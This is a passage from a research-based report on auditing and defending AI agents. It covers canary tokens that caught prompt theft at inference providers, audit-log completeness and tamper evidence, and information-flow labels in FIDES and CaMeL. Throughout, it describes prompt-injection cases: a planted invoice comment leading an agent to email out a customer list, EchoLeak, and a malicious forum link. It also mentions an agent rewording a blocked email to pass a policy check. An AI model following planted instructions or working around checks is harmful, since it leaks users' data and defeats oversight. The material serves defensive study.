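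Redaction can remove the evidence an investigator needs. A summary of Dana's call such as "invoice search, three results" would protect Harlow's data but omit the comment that caused the theft. Redaction would also have removed the evidence of EchoLeak, which was in the text of an email and the address of an image.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the short entries for a year or more and the full contents for perhaps a few weeks, in a separate encrypted store that can be opened only with a second person's approval. If the company discovers a breach after the full contents have expired, it will have only the short entries to work from. Mittwald took eight days to discover its breach, so it would still have had the full contents.

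A company can also store a keyed hash of each query, a fingerprint that only the holder of a secret key can compute. An investigator with the key can check whether two records refer to the same query, or whether the agent ran a suspicious one, even though the log doesn't contain the query text. An ordinary hash would be less safe, because anyone who stole the log could compute the hashes of likely queries and look for matches.

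### Tools that a company doesn't know about

Few figures exist on how many organisations have records like these. The security company Darktrace cites a figure that 76% of organisations call shadow AI a problem. Shadow AI means AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval or knowledge.

The figure measures concern, which is only loosely related to visibility. One company may call shadow AI a problem because its monitoring has found a lot of it, while another may be unconcerned because it has never looked. Darktrace also sells products that address the problem. An inventory of tools would help here too, but a company can't inspect an AI provider's computers even if the inventory includes that provider.

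### Planted secrets that report their own theft

A company can detect access outside its own systems by planting canary tokens there. A canary token is a fake secret, such as a password or web link, that has no legitimate use. The company monitors the account or address that the token leads to. If anyone tries to use the token, somebody has read the place where it was planted.

In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes running decoy computers with a colleague. The computers hold files that appear to contain keys for Amazon's cloud. Over six days, six rented machines took 53 sets of keys and tried to use them on Amazon's AI service, typically within ten seconds. The thief's script also looked for `/.cursor/mcp.json`, a file in which the coding tool Cursor stores its MCP connections. In the last theft, one machine took the key and another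 tried it. An alert triggered by the key's use shows that someone stole it and when they used it, but doesn't necessarily identify the machine that took it.

The industrial security company Dragos used the same technique on AI providers. Moore (2026) reported the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. HD Moore is Dragos's chief research officer and created Metasploit, a widely used security testing tool.

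From July to November, Moore's team sent about two million prompts containing fake secrets to widely used AI services. The secrets included Amazon keys for empty accounts, passwords for remote logins, unique web links and references to private code repositories (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*). Each secret went into a single prompt to a single provider, so the team could trace any use of it to the request that had leaked.

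Attackers had stolen data from three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest, the attacker took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 Amazon keys. The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, so Moore's team concluded from the bait alone that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived.

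The attacker tried some keys within hours, searched the empty accounts for more secrets and attempted to add new users. On 1 November, the same attacker used ARTEX to check which keys still worked. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems as the bait, so Dragos is almost certain that the attackers copied these requests too.

Some of the stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention (ZDR) flag, which tells the provider not to store a prompt after processing it. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Moore's explanation that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside."

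Other leaks happened without a break-in. On a marketplace where anyone can resell access to models, some sellers offered the lowest prices and logged what customers sent. One seller, on a home internet connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in with them. One of the keys tested on that seller's computer had reached the marketplace through a routing service that forwarded some of its traffic there without telling customers.

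The systems of a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those with a ZDR or "no data collection" flag. An opened link is weaker evidence than a used password, because security software often opens links automatically. MiniMax, a Chinese developer of AI models, gave this kind of explanation on 24 November. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), it said that its security monitoring had extracted links from requests, including ZDR requests, stored them in logs and opened some of them.

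Automatic scanning can't explain one case. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt containing a link, somebody posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted the whole link must have had a stored copy of the prompt.

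OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many providers, reacted quickly. According to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it removed three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (each is one provider's access point for one model), some of them only as a precaution. It is also adapting the method to run such tests continuously. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

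A theft from the provider Together AI, which had stored samples of customers' prompts for testing, also involved decoys. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that a coding agent accidentally published a credential for the samples in a public code repository. An intruder used the credential to download the samples, along with five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

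Dragos's findings show that such leaks occur at several companies, but the accounts don't give the number of providers tested, so we can't tell from three breaches how common they are. The method also detects a theft only if the thief tries the passwords planted as bait, so it would miss someone who copies prompts just to read about a company's plans.

The wholesaler could use the same technique by adding an invented customer to its BigQuery table, with an email address that appears nowhere else. A message to that address would mean the entry had left the table. The accounting system would need a different invented customer so that Ruth could tell which copy had leaked. She would also have to keep her own agents from emailing the invented customers, since an assistant told to email every customer about new prices would cause a false alert. After a real alert, she would still have to work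 out from the logs when the theft happened and which other customers' details were taken.

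## The Auditable Agents study: when a log can answer a question

If somebody emails one of the wholesaler's invented customers, Ruth will search her logs to find out how the address got out. Whether the logs help depends on what someone chose to record months earlier. In their position paper *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should design agents so that others can audit them. They set out what a log has to contain before an investigator can reach a defensible verdict, using evidence from three tools that members of the team built.

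The paper's running example is an agent that reads customer records and sends an email. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it shouldn't have. A full verdict would have five parts, each depending on a separate condition: what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and how far to trust the evidence.

### Five conditions and how to measure them

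| Condition | Main measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | Action coverage: relevant actions in the log ÷ relevant actions that occurred | Record fidelity: fields present ÷ fields needed to reconstruct the action, averaged over the logged actions |
| Coverage of the whole run | Phase coverage: phases visible in the log ÷ phases that occurred | Gap burden: total length of the missing phases, in steps or time |
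| Checkable policies | Decidability: rules that the log can decide ÷ all rules | Detection delay: time when the log first reveals a violation − time of the violation |
| Attribution | Completeness: relevant actions with a full chain of responsibility ÷ relevant actions | Chain depth: average number of links recovered per action |
| Protected evidence | Integrity level, from 0 (no protection) to 3 (signed) | Time it takes to verify the whole log |

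Relevant actions include tool calls, database queries and approvals, and the company decides which ones count as relevant. The measures come in pairs because a failure can go unnoticed with only one number. A log that records every tool call but omits the arguments and replies has perfect action coverage but very low fidelity. A log with 90% phase coverage may be missing a phase with one step or a phase with 1,000 steps.

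Phases are stretches of a run, such as a retry, an approval or a handover to another agent. Suppose a policy check blocked the agent's first email, the agent changed the text, and a person approved the second version. A log of only the sent email would not show that the agent had reworded it to get it past the check.

The chain of responsibility links the component that acted to the person who started the task. It breaks wherever a program uses a shared account like `agent-reader`.

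A company can't compute most of these fractions from the log alone, because the log doesn't show how many actions really occurred. The company also needs a second record, such as the database's own log, or a test run in which it already knows what the agent did. The study counts a run as auditable if seven of the measures meet thresholds that the company sets, but gives no guidance on where to set them.

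### Why one missing field can leave a rule undecided

Developers mostly keep logs to find bugs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient or whether the message included private data. Proposition 1 of the Auditable Agents study describes this kind of gap precisely.

The proposition covers rules that software can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Checking a log against a rule can show that the agent complied, show that it violated the rule, or be inconclusive. According to the proposition, the check is inconclusive if even one field that the rule needs is missing from the entries for all the relevant steps. A step is relevant if its entry could help show whether the agent complied, so for an approval rule the relevant steps include the approvals themselves.

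The proof is short:

1. Collect every field that the log preserves about any relevant step, and call the collection *R*.
2. Deciding the rule requires every field in *F*, so *F* has to be contained in *R*.
3. By assumption, some field in *F* appears in none of the relevant entries, so it is not in *R*.
4. *F* is therefore not contained in *R*, and the log can't decide the rule.

Without the field, a log is useless for checking this rule, however many entries it has. Nian and colleagues admit that the result isn't deep, and it follows almost entirely from step 2, which is in effect a definition of "needs". In practice, a rule may need a field only sometimes. For example, to check that no confidential data left the company by email, an auditor needs to know what kind of data an email contained only if it went to an outside address. A developer choosing what to log should therefore plan for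 the case that needs the most information.

The proposition also holds in only one direction. Having every field somewhere in the log doesn't guarantee a verdict, because *R* pools the fields from all the steps. A field recorded for one email counts as present even if the entry for another email lacks it.

### Ten actions and four rules

In an invented example, Dana asks the assistant to chase two late payers. The run contains ten relevant actions: seven database reads, one approval and two emails. The assistant's log has nine of them. The missing action is a read, which appears in the database's own log.

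An auditor needs six fields to reconstruct an action: time, account, tool, destination, arguments and reply. Each of the nine entries has the first four.

- Action coverage = 9 ÷ 10 = 90%
- Record fidelity = 4 ÷ 6 = 67%, since every entry has the same four fields

The wholesaler has four rules for such runs. The last column shows the effect of adding one field, the category of data in each message.

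| Rule | Fields it needs | Decidable now? | With a data category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approval must come before the first email | Tool, time | Yes | Yes |
| Emails may go only to addresses on an approved list | Tool, destination | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential data must not leave the company by email | Tool, destination, data category | No | Yes |
| No read may return more than 100 customers | Tool, number of customers returned | No | No |

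Decidability rises from 50% (2 of 4) to 75% (3 of 4). Record fidelity stays at 67%, because the category is not one of the six fields an auditor needs to reconstruct an action. A company that tried only to improve its fidelity score could store every reply in full and still be unable to check the rule it cares about most. The category should come from software that tracks the data, as the labels in FIDES do, because planted text can mislead a model that classifies its own emails.

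If the wholesaler also logs how many customers each read returned, Proposition 1 no longer rules out a verdict on the fourth rule. If one of the six logged reads returned 5,000 customers, the auditor can conclude that the assistant broke the rule. If all six returned fewer than 100, the auditor still can't conclude that it complied, because the unlogged read could have returned the whole customer list.

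*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026), a follow-up from the same group, builds this asymmetry into its method. One proven violation is enough to contradict a claim such as "a person approves every external email", even if other records are missing. Supporting the claim requires evidence, from a record the agent doesn't write, that the log captured every such email.

In a constructed case, the agent's log shows that a user confirmed an email in the chat window, and the mail gateway's log shows that it was delivered. But company policy requires approval from the authorization server, and that server's log contains none for this email. If the server's log is complete, the claim that the email was approved is false. An auditor who had only the agent's log might have accepted the user's confirmation as approval.

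### What protected logs fail to prove

An auditor also has to know whether anyone has changed the log since it was written. The study ranks protection against changes in levels, starting with no protection.

**Append-only logs** (level 1) accept new entries but don't let anyone delete or reorder old ones. The entries aren't cryptographically linked, so someone who gets around the storage controls, or edits an exported copy, can change an entry without leaving a trace in the log.

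**Hash-chained logs** (level 2) store a fingerprint with each entry, which the software computes from the entry's content and the previous fingerprint:

*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If somebody changes the fourth of nine entries, its fingerprint no longer matches, and correcting the fingerprint would break the link to the fifth. But anyone who controls the whole log can change the fourth entry and recompute every fingerprint from there on. They can also delete the last three entries, because the first six still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) notes that a verifier can't tell a shortened log from one that was always that length.

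**Signed logs** (level 3) add a digital signature, so an outsider can check who vouched for each entry, and an attacker without the key can't rebuild the chain. Deletions from the end can still go undetected. In a test for *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a signed and chained log exposed changed entries and forged signatures, but not deleted final entries, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. An attacker who controls the program that holds the key can also sign false entries. And if a company signs an old log, the signature doesn't show whether anyone changed the log before it was signed.

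The usual remedy for deletions is to regularly give an outside party the log's latest fingerprint and entry count. An attacker can then tamper undetected only with entries added since the last handover.

None of this reveals an entry that the software never saved. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested this with a service that approves or refuses agents' tool calls and keeps a hash-chained log. In one setup, the database confirmed each entry before the entry was safely on disk. Shaw crashed the database in five runs, and seven decisions that the service had already sent to clients vanished from the log, yet every chain still passed verification. When the service waited until each entry was on disk before answering, the log lost none of the decisions the service returned, across 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests.

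Shaw's log also recorded 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived after the client's two-second deadline, so an auditor can't assume that the agent carried out every call the log lists as approved.

### Security flaws as indirect evidence

The Auditable Agents study reports a scan of six open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, as evidence that agents in general are not ready for an audit. The scanner produced 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

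These findings provide little direct evidence about logs. The scanner reads code and configuration without running the agent. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) reports that the scanner's 57 rules check for flaws such as exposed passwords, excessive permissions and missing logins. The number of such flaws in a project doesn't show whether it keeps a full log of the agent's actions, or any log.

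Auditable Agents argues that security is a prerequisite for auditing, because an attacker who exploits a flaw may falsify the records, and a system that doesn't authenticate its agents can't show which one acted. This is plausible, but it shows only that some logs would be unreliable, not what fraction of actions or fields the six projects record. The paper itself lists predicting audit gaps from code as an open problem.

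Some of the 617 findings in the six projects may also be false alarms. The scanner found 40 of 42 known flaws and raised six false alarms on a benchmark that its developers assembled. But when they scanned OpenClaw with a later version, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions broad privileges. The scanner placed 134 of the 617 findings in its highest confidence tier, and that number is probably a better starting point than the total.

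### What checking and recording cost

The evidence on delay is more direct. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls, scans the arguments, applies rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. It records each decision in a signed hash chain. Across 1,000 calls on a local installation, the program added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes at least a second to respond, so a user wouldn't notice the delay.

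*Auditable Agents* presents the 8.3 milliseconds as the overhead of checking calls and keeping tamper-evident records. But Yuan and colleagues list four steps in the measurement: extracting the text, sending it to the checking service, classifying it and applying the rules. They don't mention signing the entry or writing it to disk.

Other measurements suggest that the cryptography would add little delay. Recording an event in a hash chain took about 22 microseconds in *AuditWeave* (2026) and 48 in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026). Deciding on a call and sealing its record together took about 2.7 milliseconds in *Proof of Execution* (2026).

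Waiting for the disk is slower. In Shaw's service, writing the entry took about 45% of the server's time for each decision. One customer organisation could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second before the slowest 1% took longer than half a second. Shaw ran everything on one laptop, so a proper server might be faster. The wholesaler's assistants make a query every 4.8 seconds on average, so it could easily use the safer setting, but a company with thousands of busy agents might have to split its log.

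### Recovering information when the logs are gone

An agent's work can also get separated from its log, for example when somebody pastes the agent's answer into a report. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a way to tell which of several agents wrote each part of a text. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor who holds all the keys scores short stretches of the text against each one and looks for the points where the best match changes.

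With four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of the text to the right agent. The team then removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks and asked a language model which agent was at fault. The model identified the right agent in 0–4% of cases without names, 22–24% with the identities the method recovered, and 33–54% with the original names. The recovered identities therefore help, but an auditor who relied on them to blame an agent would usually be wrong.

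"Recovery" also overstates what the method does, because the agents have to add the signal when they write the text. A company that hasn't set this up before an incident can't apply the method afterward, and one that rents its model would probably need the provider's help. The team didn't test whether an attacker could remove or forge the signal. Even when the method works, it shows who wrote the text, not which tools the agents called or what data they read. If the log didn't record how many customers a query returned, and no other trace of the number survives, later analysis can't recover it.

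The three strands test separate tools on separate systems. The team has not yet run a complete audit, which would measure all five conditions on one running agent and end in a verdict.

### Whether blocking makes audits unnecessary

An audit can't bring back data that has already left, so when damage can't be undone, a company should prioritise spending on stopping harmful actions. If the wholesaler could afford only one protection for its customer list, it should choose a control that stops the list from leaving.

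Nian and colleagues reply that blocking still leaves things to explain, such as why the software blocked a legitimate call or who overrode a warning. The calls it allowed matter more, because blocking software stops only what its rules cover. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its developers' own test set, but it matches calls against known patterns and can't check calls that bypass its client software. One pattern looks for personal data such as email addresses, which an ordinary payment reminder may also contain. If a harmful email gets through, the company needs a log to find out whom to warn and which rule to change.

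*Auditable Agents* also argues that blocking and auditing need much of the same machinery, because software that checks every call can also record it. This is the paper's best argument, but such a record may not be enough. *Brain API* (2026) lists six questions an auditor might ask about a decision, and an ordinary log of allowed and refused requests leaves four unanswered, including which alternatives the system considered.

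A company that combines the two has to decide what happens when the log is unavailable. By default, Shaw's service lets the calls run and leaves a marker showing that they went ahead without a decision. It can instead refuse every call it can't record, but then a database failure stops the agents. The wholesaler could reasonably block emails and bulk reads of the customer list while the log is unavailable, and let the assistant keep looking up single invoices.

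## FIDES: labels that follow data and can block its release

Software that only matches patterns, such as Aegis, can't reliably distinguish a harmless email from a leak. That requires tracking where the text came from and who may read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), an agent that Microsoft researchers designed to track both. Ordinary software outside the model labels everything the agent reads, updates the labels as the agent works, and checks them before each tool call. Because this software runs outside the model, a planted instruction that fools the model can't change the labels.

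### Two labels and a combining rule

The integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written it. The confidentiality label lists who may read it.

When the agent produces something from several inputs, the result is as restricted as its most restricted input and as trusted as its least trusted one. A single untrusted input makes the result untrusted. For lists of readers, only the people on every list remain:

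{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

FIDES is deliberately cautious and assumes that a model used everything in its context, because nobody can reliably tell which parts it used.

Two policies then decide whether a tool call may go ahead:

- An action with real consequences may run only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it.
- Data may go out only if every recipient is on its list of readers.

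The version that Costa and colleagues tested requires only one of these for email. If nothing untrusted has reached the agent, that version treats sharing the data as intended by the user.

### A support ticket in four steps

Mia, a buyer at Harlow, sends the wholesaler a support ticket about a late delivery. Dana asks the assistant to answer it. The assistant also looks up Harlow's customer record, which contains Harlow's credit limit. Only Dana and Ruth may read this record.

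| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dana makes her request | Trusted; anyone | Trusted; anyone |
| 1. The agent reads the ticket | Untrusted; Mia, Dana, Ruth | Untrusted; Mia, Dana, Ruth |
| 2. It reads the customer record | Trusted; Dana, Ruth | Untrusted; Dana, Ruth |
| 3. It drafts a reply | Untrusted; Dana, Ruth | Untrusted; Dana, Ruth |
| 4. It tries to email the reply to Mia | | FIDES blocks the call |

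The email fails both policies, because Mia is not on the list of readers and the context is untrusted. FIDES would block it whether the ticket contained an attack or the model had included too much. It would also block a harmless draft that didn't mention the credit limit, because that draft would have the same label.

If the agent had instead looked up the delivery on an order page that Mia can see, the list of readers would still include her, so the email would go out even though the context is untrusted. An instruction in the ticket could still change the email's wording, but Mia would receive only information she was already allowed to see.

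### Hiding outside text from the planning model

In this example, the context becomes untrusted at step 1 and stays that way. FIDES can avoid this by storing the ticket's text in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The model can still pass the variable to a tool, for example to forward the ticket to Ruth. Because the model never read the text, its decision to forward the ticket remains trusted.

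If the task requires reading the text, the planning model can send a question to a quarantined model, which has no tools and sees only the question and the chosen variables. Its answer goes into another variable. A planted instruction might make the quarantined model write a bad summary but can't make it send an email.

Sometimes the planning model needs the quarantined model's answer to choose its next step. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a hotel room only if the hotel's rating is above 4. The quarantined model reads the reviews and answers "true", and the planning model opens the variable holding that answer and books the room. FIDES can restrict such an answer to true or false, so an attacker who writes a review can at most flip it. A company may consider this safe enough for a hotel booking. However, Costa and colleagues left enforced answer types out of their tests, so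 the scores below don't show how well these restrictions work.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, separates the plan from the data more strictly. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts: a privileged model that writes the plan from the user's request, a quarantined model that reads untrusted data but cannot use tools, and an interpreter that carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks policies before each tool call.

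FIDES differs from CaMeL mainly in how it handles a plan that has to change. CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). FIDES lets the planning model open a variable and accept tighter restrictions from then on, so the model can read a to-do list and work out what to do next, though it may need approval to carry out that step.

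Both designs trust the tools and their descriptions, so they don't protect against tool poisoning or a server like `postmark-mcp` that secretly copies every email.

### The 2025 scores

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They paired each task with every attack in its environment. The completion rates below were measured without attacks and are simple averages over the four environments.

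| Agent | Successful attacks, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 0 | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 50% | 61% |

With the policies switched off, FIDES let 21 attacks through, because the planning model could open a variable and follow the instructions inside. Hiding text in variables mainly lets the agent complete tasks that the policies would otherwise block.

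The counts of zero successful attacks depend on correct labels. The team marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company can't do this because it doesn't know which fields future attacks will use. AgentDojo did count three successful attacks against FIDES with policies, but the team rejected them after checking by hand, since the benchmark sometimes counts a call as a successful attack even when the policies stopped it.

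The smallest drop in task completion the paper reports is 6.3%, with o1, but that figure compares the two agents with the policies off. With the policies on, completion falls from 84% to 61%. The policies are meant to cause many of these failures. For example, several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid.

### Replications and successors in 2026

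In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues, who include most of the FIDES team, reran FIDES with models newer than GPT-4o and o1 and compared it with a successor called Prudentia. Prudentia tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that it can account for them in its plans.

They argue that the earlier comparison was unfair to FIDES because it compared an agent that never asks for approval with an undefended one that could do anything, whereas real products usually ask before consequential actions. So they counted the AgentDojo tasks that each agent finished without any approval. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that has to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks this way, FIDES 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. With o4-mini and approvals allowed, FIDES finished 75.7% of tasks with about 37 approvals in total, and Prudentia finished 73.2% with about 19.

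This is a good argument for companies that already require approvals. It assumes that people reject the harmful requests, which is more likely if they have fewer requests to review.

On a second benchmark, WASP, attackers diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. Prudentia stopped every attack without asking for approval. But the only tasks were commenting on a post or upvoting it, so the agent never needed to read the text that contained the attack.

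Other teams' tests of CaMeL give a less favourable picture:

- *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) ran 90 tasks on each of five models. CaMeL held attack success to 1.3% on average, but the agents completed only 13.3% of tasks even without an attack.
- In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL cut attack success from 17.5% to 2.5% and kept 27.5% utility. PromptArmor, a competing defence, let 7.5% of attacks through but kept 90%.
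- *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) measured the cost on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench. With CaMeL, completion fell from 87.5% to 82.1% for GPT-5.5, from 88.4% to 67.0% for Claude Fable 5, and from 64.3% to 20.5% for the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.
- *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's approach to agents that work through a command line and found no measurable drop in attack success, though it limits this conclusion to its own adaptation.

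The loss of usefulness varies widely because it depends on the tasks, the model and the policies, which each team has to write for itself. Stronger models generally lose less, but not reliably, as Claude Fable 5 shows. The comparison with PromptArmor is the least favorable to CaMeL, because many companies would accept a few more successful attacks in exchange for an assistant that completes its tasks, at least where those attacks would do little harm.

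FIDES trusts its planning model until untrusted text reaches it, whereas *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) treats the model as compromised from the start. In Parallax, the model runs in its own process and can only propose actions. A separate validator checks each proposal, using sensitivity labels to spot data theft spread over several calls. Parallax also saves the state of the system before a destructive action so that someone can undo it, which would restore a deleted invoice but not recall an email that has already been sent.

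Fokou tested the validator by sending 280 harmful cases directly to it, bypassing the model. At its default setting, the validator blocked 98.9% of them with no false alarms, and at its strictest setting it blocked all of them. Fokou developed both the system and the test method. The score also covers all the layers together, so it doesn't show how much the labels contributed.

### Use in products

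Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its kit for building agents, in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) calls the feature experimental. Developers can first try it in a mode that tracks labels without blocking anything. This is probably the best way for a company to estimate how much blocking would disrupt its work, because the trial runs on the company's own tasks.

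The framework also keeps an audit log, which, according to Microsoft's documentation, records every call that FIDES blocks or holds for approval. If Mia's ticket had contained an attack, the wholesaler could learn of the attempt right away. But if a wrong label let the email through, a log of blocked calls would not contain it.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes work with GitHub to add labels to MCP. GitHub's MCP server can now attach labels to its results, and Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, has an experimental setting that enforces policies for some of that server's tools. If the user turns the setting on, the agent can't post publicly once it has read both an outsider's issue and private code, which closes the route for theft that Willison described in 2025.

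### Wrong, missing and lost labels

Whether FIDES would have stopped the theft through the comment in Harlow's invoice depends on how the comment was labeled. If it was labeled untrusted, emailing the customer list to an outsider would have failed both policies. But the comment was in the wholesaler's own database, and Microsoft's documentation gives an internal database as an example of a trusted source. If the comment was labeled trusted, the context would have stayed trusted, and the email policy from the 2025 tests would have allowed the email as if Dana had asked for it.

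The wholesaler therefore has to label each field by who could have written it, not by where it is stored. GitHub's server can mislabel data in the same way, because it treats everything in a private repository as trusted, even though an employee may have pasted an outsider's bug report there.

Microsoft gives two conflicting accounts of how the framework treats data from an unlabelled tool. The May post says it treats the data as trusted and public, while the documentation says untrusted and public. The documentation's version is safer, but it can still leak secrets. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads passwords, a policy that allows only public data to leave will let the passwords through, and only a separate policy against untrusted contexts could stop them.

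Data can also lose its label when it moves between servers. Suppose the assistant saves part of Harlow's record in a shared document through one server and reads it back through another. Unless the document keeps the label, the second server returns the text without restriction. *MCPHunt* (2026) tested agents connected to several MCP servers and found that data moved between servers in violation of policy in 11.5% to 41.3% of cases, depending on the model. A guard that tracked the data reduced the rate in a small trial with one model.

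Microsoft sends labels in MCP's general metadata field and plans to propose a standard for them. For servers that don't supply labels, it offers a gateway that adds them. Someone still has to describe each tool's output, write a function that carries the labels over, and choose a policy, which is a lot of work for a company with hundreds of tools.

Two newer designs make labels harder to lose. *Flowsh* (2026) stores them with each file, so they persist between sessions. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) signs a record of where data came from, and verification fails if an agent alters the record or drops the signature.

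### When labels accumulate

The combining rule can only tighten a label, so an agent that reads a lot can do very little without approval. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to answer 20 emails from 20 customers. After it reads the first email, the permitted readers are Dana and that customer. After the second, only Dana is left. The assistant then can't send any of the 20 replies without approval, even if each reply uses only one email.

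The restriction also prevents leaks when no attacker is involved. In an example from Microsoft, an inbox contains confidential sales figures from one colleague and a question about them from another, who isn't allowed to see them. The restriction stops the agent from sharing the figures with the second colleague.

Dana's best solution is to handle each customer in a separate conversation that starts with a clean label. Hiding emails in variables also helps. Otherwise, Dana has to approve all 20 replies.

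### Leaks and false answers that the labels miss

FIDES guarantees only that data doesn't flow out directly. An attacker who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something from its choices. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a related leak. The attacker lists true and invented claims about a person on a shared page and asks the agent to tidy it up. The agent refuses to delete the true entries, which shows the attacker which ones they are.

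Their defence, FlowSeal, labels records by owner and checks every attempt to write or share, regardless of how the model interprets its task. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, it reduced this leak from 34.7% under an earlier defence to zero. Across all their tests, 0% to 3.3% of the protected items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, against 75.9% for the best competing defence. This gap is much smaller than in most of the CaMeL tests. However, FlowSeal can make mistakes because it relies on a language model to judge whether a text reveals a protected record. It also doesn't try to stop prompt injection.

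A wrong answer on Dana's screen is harder to prevent, because FIDES doesn't normally treat showing text to the user as a consequential action. One of AgentDojo's attacks makes the agent recommend a particular place to visit. Costa and colleagues did not count this as a successful injection, because it neither changed the agent's actions nor leaked data. That is reasonable for a travel tip, but if a planted email makes the assistant give Dana the wrong payment terms, she may act on them, and no policy will check what she does.

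The program that displays the answer can at least mark untrusted text. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that work over many requests, replaces text that fails its policy with a redaction marker. Redaction is safer, but Dana would often lose the part she asked for.

An agent's answers can also leak data through links. Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved hosts as public channels, so that private data can't go into them. This rule would not have stopped EchoLeak, because its image request went to an approved Microsoft host.

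### Tasks that need outside instructions

Some legitimate tasks require an agent to act on text written by outsiders. A supplier's bill states the amount and the account to pay, and a developer may want an agent to follow the advice in a Sentry report. A policy that bars untrusted text from influencing actions blocks these tasks along with attacks.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) tests a difficult case in which a user asks how to install a program, and the top answer on a forum links to a malicious copy, with fake replies vouching for it. The agent needs a link from somewhere, and nothing in the text looks like an instruction to misbehave. The paper adds that an agent can check some values, such as a repository's name, only against the repository itself. If the policy treats that source as untrusted too, the agent can't complete the task.

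Prudentia lets the user endorse a piece of outside text, which makes all of it trusted from then on. If an email contains ten jobs, the user can endorse it once instead of approving ten actions, but the endorsement also covers any instruction the user overlooked. If a supplier emails new bank details, Dana would do better to approve the payment separately, after phoning the supplier on a number she already has.
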